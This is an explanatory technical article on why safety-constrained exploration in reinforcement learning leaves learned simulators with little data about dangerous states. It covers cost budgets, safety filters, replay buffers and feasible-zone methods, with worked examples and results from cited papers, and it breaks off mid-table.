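# How Safe Exploration Leaves Learned Simulators Uninformed About Danger

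## Learned simulators and safe exploration

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a program that learns from recorded experience to predict the results of actions. An engineered simulator instead runs on equations that people wrote in advance. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use learned simulators for planning, training and testing. Safe exploration is the requirement that an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions and learns from the results, stay safe during its training as well as afterwards. This requirement conflicts with the aim of making a learned simulator accurate, because the simulator's predictions are only as good as the experience it learned from, and an agent that avoids danger provides no record of it.

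Suppose engineers log a test car for a year while a limiter keeps it well inside the grip of its tyres. The logs contain no skids, so a simulator trained on them has no example of one. This gap matters because skidding differs from ordinary cornering. In ordinary cornering, a tyre's sideways force grows as the wheel points further from the direction of travel, but near the limit of grip the force levels off and the car slides. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) describes a drift as a controllable loss of grip, with strongly nonlinear behaviour in both tyres and chassis. The limited car's logs don't show where the force levels off, so a model that simply extends the rising trend will predict that a swerving car turns when the real one would spin.

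The problem seems to lie more in the training data than in the learning method. *SPLIT* (2026), a paper on vehicle modelling, lists several neural-network models that helped control cars close to the limit of grip and in drifts beyond it. It also warns that such models generalise poorly to operating conditions missing from their training data.

### States, actions and transitions

The state $s$ is the set of numbers that describe the situation at one moment, such as the car's speed, heading and rate of turn. The action $a$ is what the agent does (steering, throttle, brake), and $s'$ is the state that follows a fraction of a second later. One recorded step, $(s, a, s')$, is a transition. The real world's transition dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each next state. The agent has no access to that function, so the learned simulator approximates it, usually with a neural network that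 takes $s$ and $a$ as input and predicts the next state. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions are close to the recorded next states.

When the input is a camera image, the network typically compresses it into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change, as *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) describes. Many models also predict a reward, which scores progress on the task, and a cost, which scores harm. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, train all of these on the same stored transitions. If a cautious agent has never incurred a cost, a cost model that outputs zero for every state and action fits that data perfectly.

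Planning is the most direct use of a learned simulator. In model predictive control, the common scheme that Latyshev and colleagues build on, the agent generates many candidate action sequences and runs each through the simulator for a fixed number of steps. It discards those whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold, carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. A dangerous sequence passes this check if its predicted cost is too low.

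Developers also train agents inside the simulator. The agent acts in the model, and the predicted outcomes become training data for its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The appeal, according to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), is that imagined attempts replace costly physical trial and error. Dreamer 4, for example, learned to play Minecraft inside a video model trained largely on recorded play. But as the policy learns, it starts to reach states that the recordings lack. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on those states.

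Learned simulators are also used to test robot policies before release. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluates its policies inside a simulator built on Veo, a video model. The survey's standard for such tests is agreement with results on real robots. A simulator could meet this sensible standard on everyday tasks and still be unchecked on accidents, unless the comparison also includes crashes of real robots.

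### What the training loss leaves out

The reason why missing data do so much damage is visible in the quantity that training minimises, the loss. In its simplest form it is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(s,a),\, s')\,\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the simulator with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the prediction error on one transition (for instance the squared distance between predicted and actual next state), and $D$ is the distribution of the recorded data. Now divide the data in two. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of transitions that come from the hazardous region, the states and actions that are failures or lead unavoidably to one. Then

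$$L(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{hazard}}(\theta)$$

If the agent never enters the hazardous region, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the second term disappears. Two simulators that agree on every ordinary manoeuvre then have the same loss, even if one predicts that the swerving car spins and the other predicts that it gets round the bend safely. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training method's bias towards smooth functions. This extrapolation can be right, particularly close to the data and where the physics changes gradually, but the loss doesn't measure whether it is. Neither does a test on held-back data if those data come from the same cautious driving.

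A few accidents in the training data may not help much, because they barely affect the average loss. If ten of a million transitions are skids, and a simulator's average error is 1 on ordinary driving and 100 on skids, the skids contribute 0.001 to a loss of about 1. Reducing the ordinary error by 0.2% would lower the loss twice as much as predicting every skid perfectly.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe a version of this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, for networks that estimate the future reward of an action. They argue that once a policy has learned to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophic states become a vanishingly small part of the training distribution, so the network forgets them and the policy can gradually return to them. Their agents kept revisiting catastrophes even on toy problems. The experiments are indirect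 evidence because these networks were not world models, but training averages error over the data in the same way for both.

### Coverage and two kinds of uncertainty

Coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the training data include. A million kilometres of driving on dry motorways provides a lot of data but little coverage. Coverage can be low even without a safety rule. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), on uncrewed ground vehicles, reports that simple methods of collecting driving data reach only a small part of the range of forward and turning speeds that can be commanded together. These methods also sample only small accelerations, which limits what a model can learn about slip.

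An input is out of distribution when it is unlike anything in the training data, such as a snowy road for a simulator trained on data from a desert. The difference can look small to a person. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to cross a bridge over lava and then moved the bridge by one cell. The agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point for each step. After a million training steps, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the altered world and sometimes ran straight at the lava.

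Uncertainty about an outcome can be random or epistemic. Random uncertainty comes from the world itself, and no amount of data removes it. The next roll of a fair die is as uncertain after a million rolls as before. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and shrinks as data arrive, as when weighing a sealed parcel ends uncertainty about its weight. For the limited car's simulator, a gust of wind on a bridge is random. Uncertainty about how the car moves past the limit of grip is mostly epistemic, and a few hundred recorded skids would remove much of it, but the limiter rules out those recordings.

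### Safety during training

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current information in order to learn from the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, explores freely, often by picking actions at random. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration algorithms assume the world is ergodic, which means that some course of action leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter, however, cannot take off again, and the paper says that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration was complete.

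Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every policy the agent runs during training to be safe, as well as the final one. Each state has a constraint value $h(x_t)$, which must stay at or below zero at every step of every interaction with the real environment, indefinitely. They also assume that nobody can stop a run once it has begun, so the agent can't drive at a wall and rely on someone to end the experiment before it crashes. Other formulations set the limit differently, and some tolerate a small amount of harm, but all of them apply the limit during training.

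Another of the gridworlds shows that safe exploration requires more than ending up with a safe policy. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal, and at every step it receives its distance from the water. Both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to solve the task, and there was little to object to in their final policies. But both first stepped into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm had a way to use the distance reading as a constraint.

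For training a simulator, though, those hundred-odd drownings are the valuable part of the log, because they are the only transitions that show that water breaks the robot. An agent that met the requirement from the start would have produced none of them, and a simulator trained on its log could model water as if it were floor.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

The difficulty is older than the current interest in world models. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. They concluded that the agent needs some knowledge from outside its own interaction with the world to avoid such states altogether. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, made the same point about model-free agents, which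 learn the value of actions directly and have no simulator. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. In their experiments on three Atari games, agents without human oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

A simulator might predict a catastrophe that the agent has never experienced, and Saunders and colleagues grant that agents with models have some advantage here. That advantage depends on how far experience of safe actions carries over to unsafe ones. Latyshev and colleagues find a similar conflict in learning the model itself, because the agent has to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate world model but would have to know all such states beforehand to avoid them.

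Liaw and Plaut (2025) formalize this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, their agent either commits to an action or abstains, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it gives $1 - L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ measures how far the situation is from familiar ones and $L$ is how fast outcomes can worsen with distance. Committing far from familiar situations is disastrous in the second world, but an agent that abstains receives zero in both, so it can only learn which world it is in by risking catastrophe. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation over $T$ rounds is at distance $T$, no algorithm can guarantee that its losses relative to the best choices grow more slowly than $T$.

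The best-known statement of the problem in AI safety comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents. The paper argues that exploration is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can often write rules against the few disasters they foresee, such as a helicopter flying too low. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where far more failures are possible.

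They suggested that other sources of information could replace some of the dangerous experience. Expert demonstrations might reduce or even remove the need to explore, and an agent might learn about danger in a simulated environment before acting more conservatively in the real one. They expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Learning about danger in simulation also requires a simulator that already contains the danger, and one learned from a cautious agent's own record does not.

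*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration separately from distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike its training data and makes errors with high confidence. The two problems are hard to separate for a learned simulator, because the more strictly an agent avoids danger while exploring, the more surely dangerous states fall outside the training distribution of any model trained on its experience.

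## How safety constraints change the training data

How much a cautious agent's training data leaves out about danger depends on the kind of safety constraint. Some constraints allow accidents early in training, while others turn the agent back well before it is in trouble. Dividing danger into three layers makes these constraints easier to compare. The outermost layer, the approach, contains states where the agent is near a failure but can still avoid it. Next are unrecoverable states, where the failure hasn't happened yet but no available action can prevent it. The innermost layer is the failure itself and its aftermath.

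*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) illustrates the difference with two cars heading for a pedestrian. One can still stop in time. The other hasn't hit anyone yet, but it is so close and moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car is in the approach. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car can't swerve, it is in an unrecoverable state and will hit the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second.

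A simulator could learn that boundary from hard braking on an empty road, because the brakes work the same way whether or not someone is standing ahead. It cannot do this where the physics changes, as it does when tyres lose their grip. Braking data also cannot show what a collision does to the car or the pedestrian.

The boundary between safe and unsafe states is often hard to see at the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) points out that when a four-legged robot slightly scuffs its foot, the scuff may violate no constraint and still put the robot in an unrecoverable state several steps later. Unless the log continues until the fall, someone labeling the data won't learn that the scuff mattered.

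### Limits on average cost

A common way to formalize safety is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward and $C$ the cost of each step. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$, both below 1, make later steps count for less. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it despite occasional disasters. Ignoring discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in 24 episodes and a cost of 600 in the next averages 24 per episode, which is within a budget of 25.

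Many algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes. If $\lambda$ starts near zero, the agent initially behaves as though harm hardly mattered. The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget, so the method depends on violations to correct itself.

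Experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without entering hazards, support this. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) reports that two established algorithms, CPO and LAMBDA, took roughly 1.5 million of 5 million training steps to get within the cost limit. Only the paper's own method, CERL, stayed within it throughout. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CPO and a Lagrangian method violated the constraint repeatedly, especially early in training, and still did so after their policies had settled. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) measures how long agents remain in unsafe conditions without a break. On one Safety Gymnasium task, all five algorithms scored lower on this measure later in training than earlier. The largest drop was from 0.71 to 0.26,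 and the smallest was from 0.83 to 0.77.

A simulator trained on such a run therefore gets data from all three layers, with most of the hazard data coming from the beginning. Some hazard data can still arrive later. If the limit is 20 unsafe steps per episode, a policy that uses all of them contributes 20 unsafe steps each episode. But these are probably a narrow selection, since a trained policy will use the steps it is allowed where they earn the most reward, for example by cutting across the corner of a hazard on the shortest route.

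An algorithm with a budget of zero can still violate constraints because it has to estimate expected cost from experience, and the stricter target can make learning unstable. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero for ten standard algorithms to aim for almost certain safety. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit from the usual 25 to zero, the Lagrangian methods failed to reach a reasonable reward. Latyshev and colleagues compared budgets of 25 and 2 for one such method. On the navigation task PointGoal1, the tighter budget lowered the final cost per episode from 19.7 to 13.5 and the reward from 14.5 to 8.5. On the harder PointGoal2, the final cost was about 35 with either budget.

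### Filters that correct actions

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that fail the check. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed one for physical systems such as datacentre cooling, where temperatures must always stay below a threshold.

Their filter uses a safety signal $\bar c(s)$, a measured quantity such as a temperature, and an upper limit $C$. A small neural network $g(s)$ estimates how strongly each part of the action moves the signal. The filter then predicts the next value as

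$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

This prediction is linear in the action, so there is an exact formula for the smallest correction that meets the limit. If the policy proposes action $\mu$, the agent carries out

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda^* g(s), \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top \mu + \bar c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a server room is at 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and turning the fans down by one unit warms the room by 2 degrees. The policy proposes turning them down by one unit, which would bring the room to 26. Then $\lambda^* = (2 + 24 - 25)/4 = 0.25$, and the corrected action is $1 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ units, for a predicted temperature of exactly 25. The formula assumes at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for obstacle avoidance, where usually only one obstacle is closest.

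To train $g$, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per task with random actions from random starting points, and ended each episode at a time limit or at the first violation. The data therefore cover the lead-up to a violation in detail but not what happens afterward. The filter doesn't need data on the aftermath, such as what hitting a wall does to a robot, because the engineers have already set the limit and the filter only has to predict whether the next step crosses it. To allow for inertia, they also had the filter act before the limit was reached. In one task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the filter began correcting its course once it left the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

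With the filter on, the agent never violated a constraint in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Without it, a significant share of episodes ended in violations even when the agent was penalised for going near the boundary. The count of zero excludes pretraining, when random episodes could still end in violations. For real systems, Dalal and colleagues have in mind pretraining on existing logs from plants where a conservative backup controller takes over when a warning is triggered.

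Dalal and colleagues tried generating the pretraining data by picking one random action per episode and holding it throughout. The network's prediction error fell, but the filter it produced was worse. They concluded that how exploratory the data was mattered more than low validation error. A developer who judged the network only by validation error would have chosen the dataset that produced the worse filter.

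If the safety filter works, the filtered agent's record contains approaches to danger only up to the filter's margin, so a simulator trained on it has no examples from beyond that point. The simulator can also learn the wrong effects of actions if the log records the action the policy proposed and omits the filter's correction. For example, it will learn that full thrust towards a wall results in a gentle slowdown. Developers can avoid this by logging the executed action.

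The method also works only when one or a few corrections can avert the danger. Ju and colleagues argue that checking one step ahead is not enough for walking robots, whose falls develop over many time steps. They train a network to predict whether the robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps, using simulated runs labelled by whether the robot fell. Their filter can therefore react earlier, but it needs recorded falls for training, which Dalal and colleagues' method did not. Other filters predict ahead with a model of the dynamics, which may itself be learned.

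### Penalties on imagined failures

An agent can also simulate failures in its world model and learn to avoid them in reality. In the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, engineers specify which states count as violations, such as a robot lying on the ground. The agent starts from states it has visited in reality and runs its policy in the world model for ten steps. Once it enters a violating state, it receives a penalty $C$ at every step forever.

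The penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent can earn on the way to the failure. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an unrecoverable state. A doomed agent can collect the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for at most that long and then pays $C$ for ever, while a safe agent receives at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ at every step. Comparing the two discounted sums, they show that the safe action is worth more whenever

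$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough if failure follows within 10 steps. If failure can take 100 steps, the penalty has to be above 1.73, because discounting gives a distant failure less weight.

This guarantee holds only if the true next state falls within the range the model predicts. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that far from the data, this range may have to be so wide that no action qualifies as safe. Their practical version averages over an ensemble of models instead of calculating the worst case, because planning for the worst prediction was too conservative and held back exploration.

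The algorithm reduces real violations but does not eliminate them. It collects its first data with a random policy, and the agent still falls during training. On four simulated robot tasks, it matched or outperformed model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but made reward grow more slowly. Each real violation ends the episode, so the data include the approach to failure, the unrecoverable states and the moment of failure, but nothing after it.

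The algorithm uses imagined failures to train the policy but refits the world model only on real transitions, so imagined failures give the model no new information. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot keeps its balance after a certain step, the policy receives no penalty for that step in imagination. The agent then tries it in reality and falls, which gives the model new data. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, the agent may avoid a harmless action and never collect the data that would correct the error.

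### Constraints on every step

A stricter approach permits only actions the agent already has reason to consider safe. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of known safe states and tries only state-action pairs known to meet the safety constraint. A limit on expected cost has a similar effect if it applies from the first episode, because the agent can then try only policies known to be safe (*ActSafe*, 2024). If the guarantee holds, the record contains no failures, and it covers the states leading up to failure only as far as the agent could certify them in advance. The certified region, or feasible zone, can grow as the agent collects data.

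Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their agent may follow an exploration policy only if, whenever someone recalls it, it could get back to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the world, and the return plan must be one the agent could actually follow. In their example, two maps are equally likely, and the way back from a certain place follows a different route on each. Going there is unsafe because the agent wouldn't know which route to take.

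Deciding whether a policy with this guarantee exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute and implies the original one. The agent remains safe but rejects some policies that also meet the original condition.

In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. The measure of success was the fall in entropy, or total uncertainty, of the rover's model of the terrain. Entropy fell by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, by 12,660 at 0.90 and by 35,975 at 0.70. Without any safety constraint it fell by only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater.

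Some caution helps an agent learn more, because an agent that destroys or traps itself stops collecting data. Once it is cautious enough to survive, though, further caution reduces how much it learns. The rover learned nearly five times as much at a safety level of 0.70 as at 0.98.

The rover could model a crater without entering it because it could measure the height of distant terrain and had a known limit on the slopes it could climb. Many agents lack this advantage. A car, for example, can't measure in advance how it will behave in a skid.

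### How hazard data disappear from memory

Even when accidents enter the training data, they may not stay there. Many algorithms train on a replay buffer, a fixed-size memory in which each new transition replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, and 5% of an agent's first 100,000 steps are hazardous but only 0.1% of later steps are. When the buffer fills, it contains 5,900 hazardous transitions, 5,000 of them from the early period. The next 100,000 steps overwrite that entire period and add only 100 hazardous transitions, which leaves 1,000. A random training batch of 256 transitions then contains an average of about 0.26 hazardous ones, down from about 1.5.

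An unlimited memory would keep the early accidents, but their share of the data would shrink as training continued. After ten million steps, the memory would hold 14,900 hazardous transitions, or 0.15% of the total.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy task that shows the effect on a policy. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but dies if she walks off the edge. A standard value-learning network quickly found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always walking uphill, and the player died again.

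Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will occur within a set number of steps. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this prediction from the value of risky actions. It also stores the states that preceded each catastrophe in a separate memory and draws half of every batch for the fear network from that memory. On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Seaquest, the agents earned more reward but had about as many catastrophes as before.

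The contents of the separate memory matter as much as its existence. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first stored the five states before each fall. In some runs the agent kept failing because the stored states were mostly ones in which it was already too late to prevent the fall. They then extended the window to 20 steps, which added the states leading up to that point. They also found that replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear network did no better than the standard algorithm.

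Ju and colleagues use the same arrangement for their walking robot, with separate memories for safe and unsafe transitions and a fixed ratio between them in each batch. Both designs protect a failure predictor, which is simpler than a world model, but imbalance affects world models too. Latyshev and colleagues found that the high ratio of safe to unsafe transitions slowed learning of their model's cost components.

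Storing accidents permanently solves the problem of forgetting and takes little space, but it can't supply accidents that never happened. The stored failures come mostly from an unskilled early policy, and a car that crashed at 30 kilometres per hour while learning to steer provides little evidence about losing control at 120. If every episode stopped at the violation, the stored data also won't include what would have happened afterwards.

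Replaying accidents more often than they occur can also distort a simulator's probabilities. Suppose 0.1% of transitions end in failure, and a developer replays failures until they make up half of each batch. A network that learns the chance of failure from these batches would estimate a true risk of 1% as about 91%. That may be acceptable in a fear penalty, where it produces extra caution, but a simulator should predict how often failures actually occur. The developer can avoid the distortion by selecting transitions by situation instead of outcome, for example by replaying all emergency stops on wet roads, whether or not they succeeded.

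### Reward against violations

Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict between avoiding unsafe states and learning an accurate model. In practice, they say, the cost threshold has to be large enough to allow exploration but small enough to make the final policy safe. They tested fixed thresholds in an agent that plans with a world model. When the threshold was very low, the agent explored little and barely improved. Raising the threshold sharply increased violations.

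Their own method, SPOWL, sets the threshold from the agent's current behaviour. It prefers plans predicted to earn at least the current policy's average reward and incur no more than its average cost. They compared it with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, which is designed for almost no violations. The table gives results after 5 million training steps on two of their seven tasks.

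| Task | Method | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| PointGoal1 | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| PointGoal1 | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| PointGoal2 | TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 164.1 |
| PointGoal2 | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |

The amount of reward lost to safety constraints varies a lot between tasks. On PointGoal1, SPOWL lost almost no reward and removed nearly all of the final cost. On PointGoal2, it lost half the reward, and SafeDreamer, which ended with no cost, lost about four fifths. Some of these differences may reflect the quality of the algorithms more than an unavoidable tradeoff between reward and safety, since SafeDreamer had both lower reward and higher cost than SPOWL on PointGoal1.

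The last column matters most for a simulator's training data. SafeDreamer's final policy on PointGoal2 incurred no cost, but its training run accumulated about 110,000 units of cost over 5 million steps. A world model trained on the whole run would have plenty of hazard data, while one trained only on the final policy's behaviour might have none. Latyshev and colleagues say SPOWL's most notable limitation is that it violates constraints early in training, and they are working to reduce these violations. If they succeed, the world model will have fewer examples of hazards to learn from.

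## How far safe exploration can extend a model

A cautious agent can learn about actions it has never tried only if it starts by assuming something about how the results of different actions are related. Without such an assumption, it can't be sure that even its first step is safe. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out that if nothing is known about a robot's dynamics, then for any starting point, some possible dynamics would quickly carry the robot out of the safe region.

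Most methods assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If the agent also knows how much those results can differ, it can use the result of the nearest action it has tried to work out a best and a worst case for an untried one. It then takes only actions that are safe even in the worst case. Each result narrows the range for neighbouring actions, and some of those become safe to try.

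### A braking test in front of a wall

Suppose a robot car with a top speed of 8 m/s has to learn its stopping distance at different speeds, and its only test track ends at a wall 10 metres past the braking point. The true stopping distance from speed $u$ is $d(u) = 0.25u^2$ metres, but the car isn't given this formula. It is given a safe starting speed, 2 m/s, and the assumption that each extra metre per second adds at most 4 metres to the stopping distance. The assumption is correct because the true slope, $0.5u$, reaches 4 only at top speed.

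Once the car has measured its stopping distance at a speed $u_i$, the assumption limits the distance at every other speed $u$:

$$d(u_i) - 4\,|u - u_i| \;\le\; d(u) \;\le\; d(u_i) + 4\,|u - u_i|$$

The test at 2 m/s gives a stopping distance of 1 metre. In the worst case, the distance reaches 10 metres at 4.25 m/s, so the car can safely test any speed up to that. At 4.25 m/s it stops after 4.52 metres, which raises the safe limit to $4.25 + (10 - 4.52)/4 = 5.62$ m/s. Further tests at the limit raise it to 6.15 and then 6.29 m/s, and it converges on 6.32 m/s, where the car stops just as it reaches the wall. The car has therefore found essentially every safe speed without an accident.

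The car's model of higher speeds is still poor. At 8 m/s the limits on the stopping distance are 3.3 and 16.7 metres, and the true value is 16. Those limits allow for the car stopping with more than 6 metres to spare or hitting the wall hard. No further safe test would narrow that range, and none of the tests provides data on the impact, such as whether the car bounces or what breaks.

The car's safety depends on the slope it assumes. With a slope of 1, the worst case at 8 m/s after the first test is only 7 metres, so the car would try its top speed at once and hit the wall at about 4.9 m/s. This mistake would be easy to make, because the true slope never exceeds 1 at speeds up to 2 m/s, and a car that estimated the slope from its own slow driving would get about 1.

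Even an estimate of the steepest slope based on every safe speed would be too low. The steepest slope below 6.32 m/s is 3.16, and with that value the model would put the stopping distance at 8 m/s between 4.7 and 15.3 metres, a range that excludes the true distance. The car would stay safe in this case, but its simulator would be wrong about the dangerous speeds, and nothing in its output would show the error.

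An assumed slope that is too high wastes time instead. With a slope of 10, the first test raises the limit only to 2.9 m/s. If the car can choose any speed, it still approaches 6.32 m/s in many small steps. If it can drive only at whole-number speeds, it never gets past 2 m/s, because 3 m/s is above the limit.

### The uncertain model and the feasible zone

The car had to bound only one number, but Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole simulator, in a world without randomness. For each state $s$ and action $a$, their uncertain model $\hat f$ gives the set of next states that the agent can't yet rule out, which must include the true next state. The set has no probabilities attached, because strict safety requires even unlikely next states to be safe.

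A feasible zone $Z$ under this model is a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions:

- Every state in $Z$ satisfies the safety constraint, $h(s) \le 0$.
- For every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$, each next state in $\hat f(s,a)$ is a state for which $Z$ contains at least one action.

An agent that starts in the zone therefore always has another permitted action, whichever of the possible next states occurs. The union of all such zones is itself the largest one. When the model becomes more precise, each set $\hat f(s,a)$ shrinks, the second condition becomes easier to meet, and the largest zone can grow.

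To find the largest zone, Yang and colleagues calculate how soon a violation could happen if the world always produced the worst possible next state and the agent always answered with its best action:

$$G(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1 - c(s)\big)\,\gamma \max_{s' \in \hat f(s,a)} \; \min_{a'} \; G(s',a')$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is below 1. If a violation could come after $N$ steps, $G$ equals $\gamma^N$. If the agent can avoid violations forever, $G$ is zero, and all such pairs form the largest feasible zone.

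### Why the zone needs continuity to grow

Suppose $Z$ is the largest feasible zone under the agent's current model, and an updated model lets it grow by some extra pairs. The enlarged zone was not feasible under the old model, because $Z$ was the largest feasible zone. So under the old model, at least one of the extra pairs had a possible next state outside the enlarged zone, and the updated model must have ruled out that next state. The zone can therefore grow only if the agent learns something about an action that it has not taken and was not yet allowed to take.

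All of the agent's data come from inside the zone, though. Yang and colleagues conclude that the zone can grow only if the environment has some form of continuity, so that data from inside the zone limit what can happen outside it. They prove that growth requires new information about untried actions, but argue only informally that this requires continuity. Their conclusion seems slightly too narrow, since any assumption that links tried actions to untried ones would be enough. A physical equation, for example, is a stronger assumption than smoothness and can extend what the agent learns further beyond its data.

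The assumption they choose is Lipschitz continuity, the general version of the car's maximum slope. The distance between two next states can be at most $L$ times the distance between the two state-action pairs that led to them:

$$\|f(s_1,a_1) - f(s_2,a_2)\| \;\le\; L\,\|(s_1,a_1) - (s_2,a_2)\|$$

Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. The agent then tries every pair in that zone, which narrows each pair's set of possible next states to the one observed. For pairs outside the zone, SEE keeps only the next states that some function with slope at most $L$ could produce while also matching the rest of the model. The smaller sets allow a larger zone, and the cycle repeats.

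Checking every candidate exactly is impractical. Yang and colleagues relate the problem to finding cliques in a graph, which has no known efficient general method. Their practical check discards a candidate only if, at some other state-action pair, all the remaining next states are too far away to be compatible with it. This faster check keeps some candidates that an exact check would discard, so the agent stays safe but may end up with a smaller zone.

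The sets of possible next states never grow and the zone never shrinks, so on a finite grid the process has to stop. Yang and colleagues call the stopping point the equilibrium of safe exploration. The zone is then as large as the model allows, and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Game theorists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players may hold mistaken beliefs that the results of their own play never contradict.

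### What happened on three small tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SEE in simulation, on grids small enough for them to compute the true largest feasible zone for comparison. In the double integrator task, the agent pushes a point along a line and must keep its position and speed within limits. In the pendulum task, it must keep a swinging rod's angle and speed within limits. The agent never violated a constraint in either task.

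The table shows how results depended on what the agent knew at the start. The last two columns give the average number of false next states that the model still allowed for each state-action pair. "Outside" refers to the hazardous region, which lies outside the true largest feasible zone.

| Task | Setting | Rounds | Share of true zone found | False next states inside | False next states outside |
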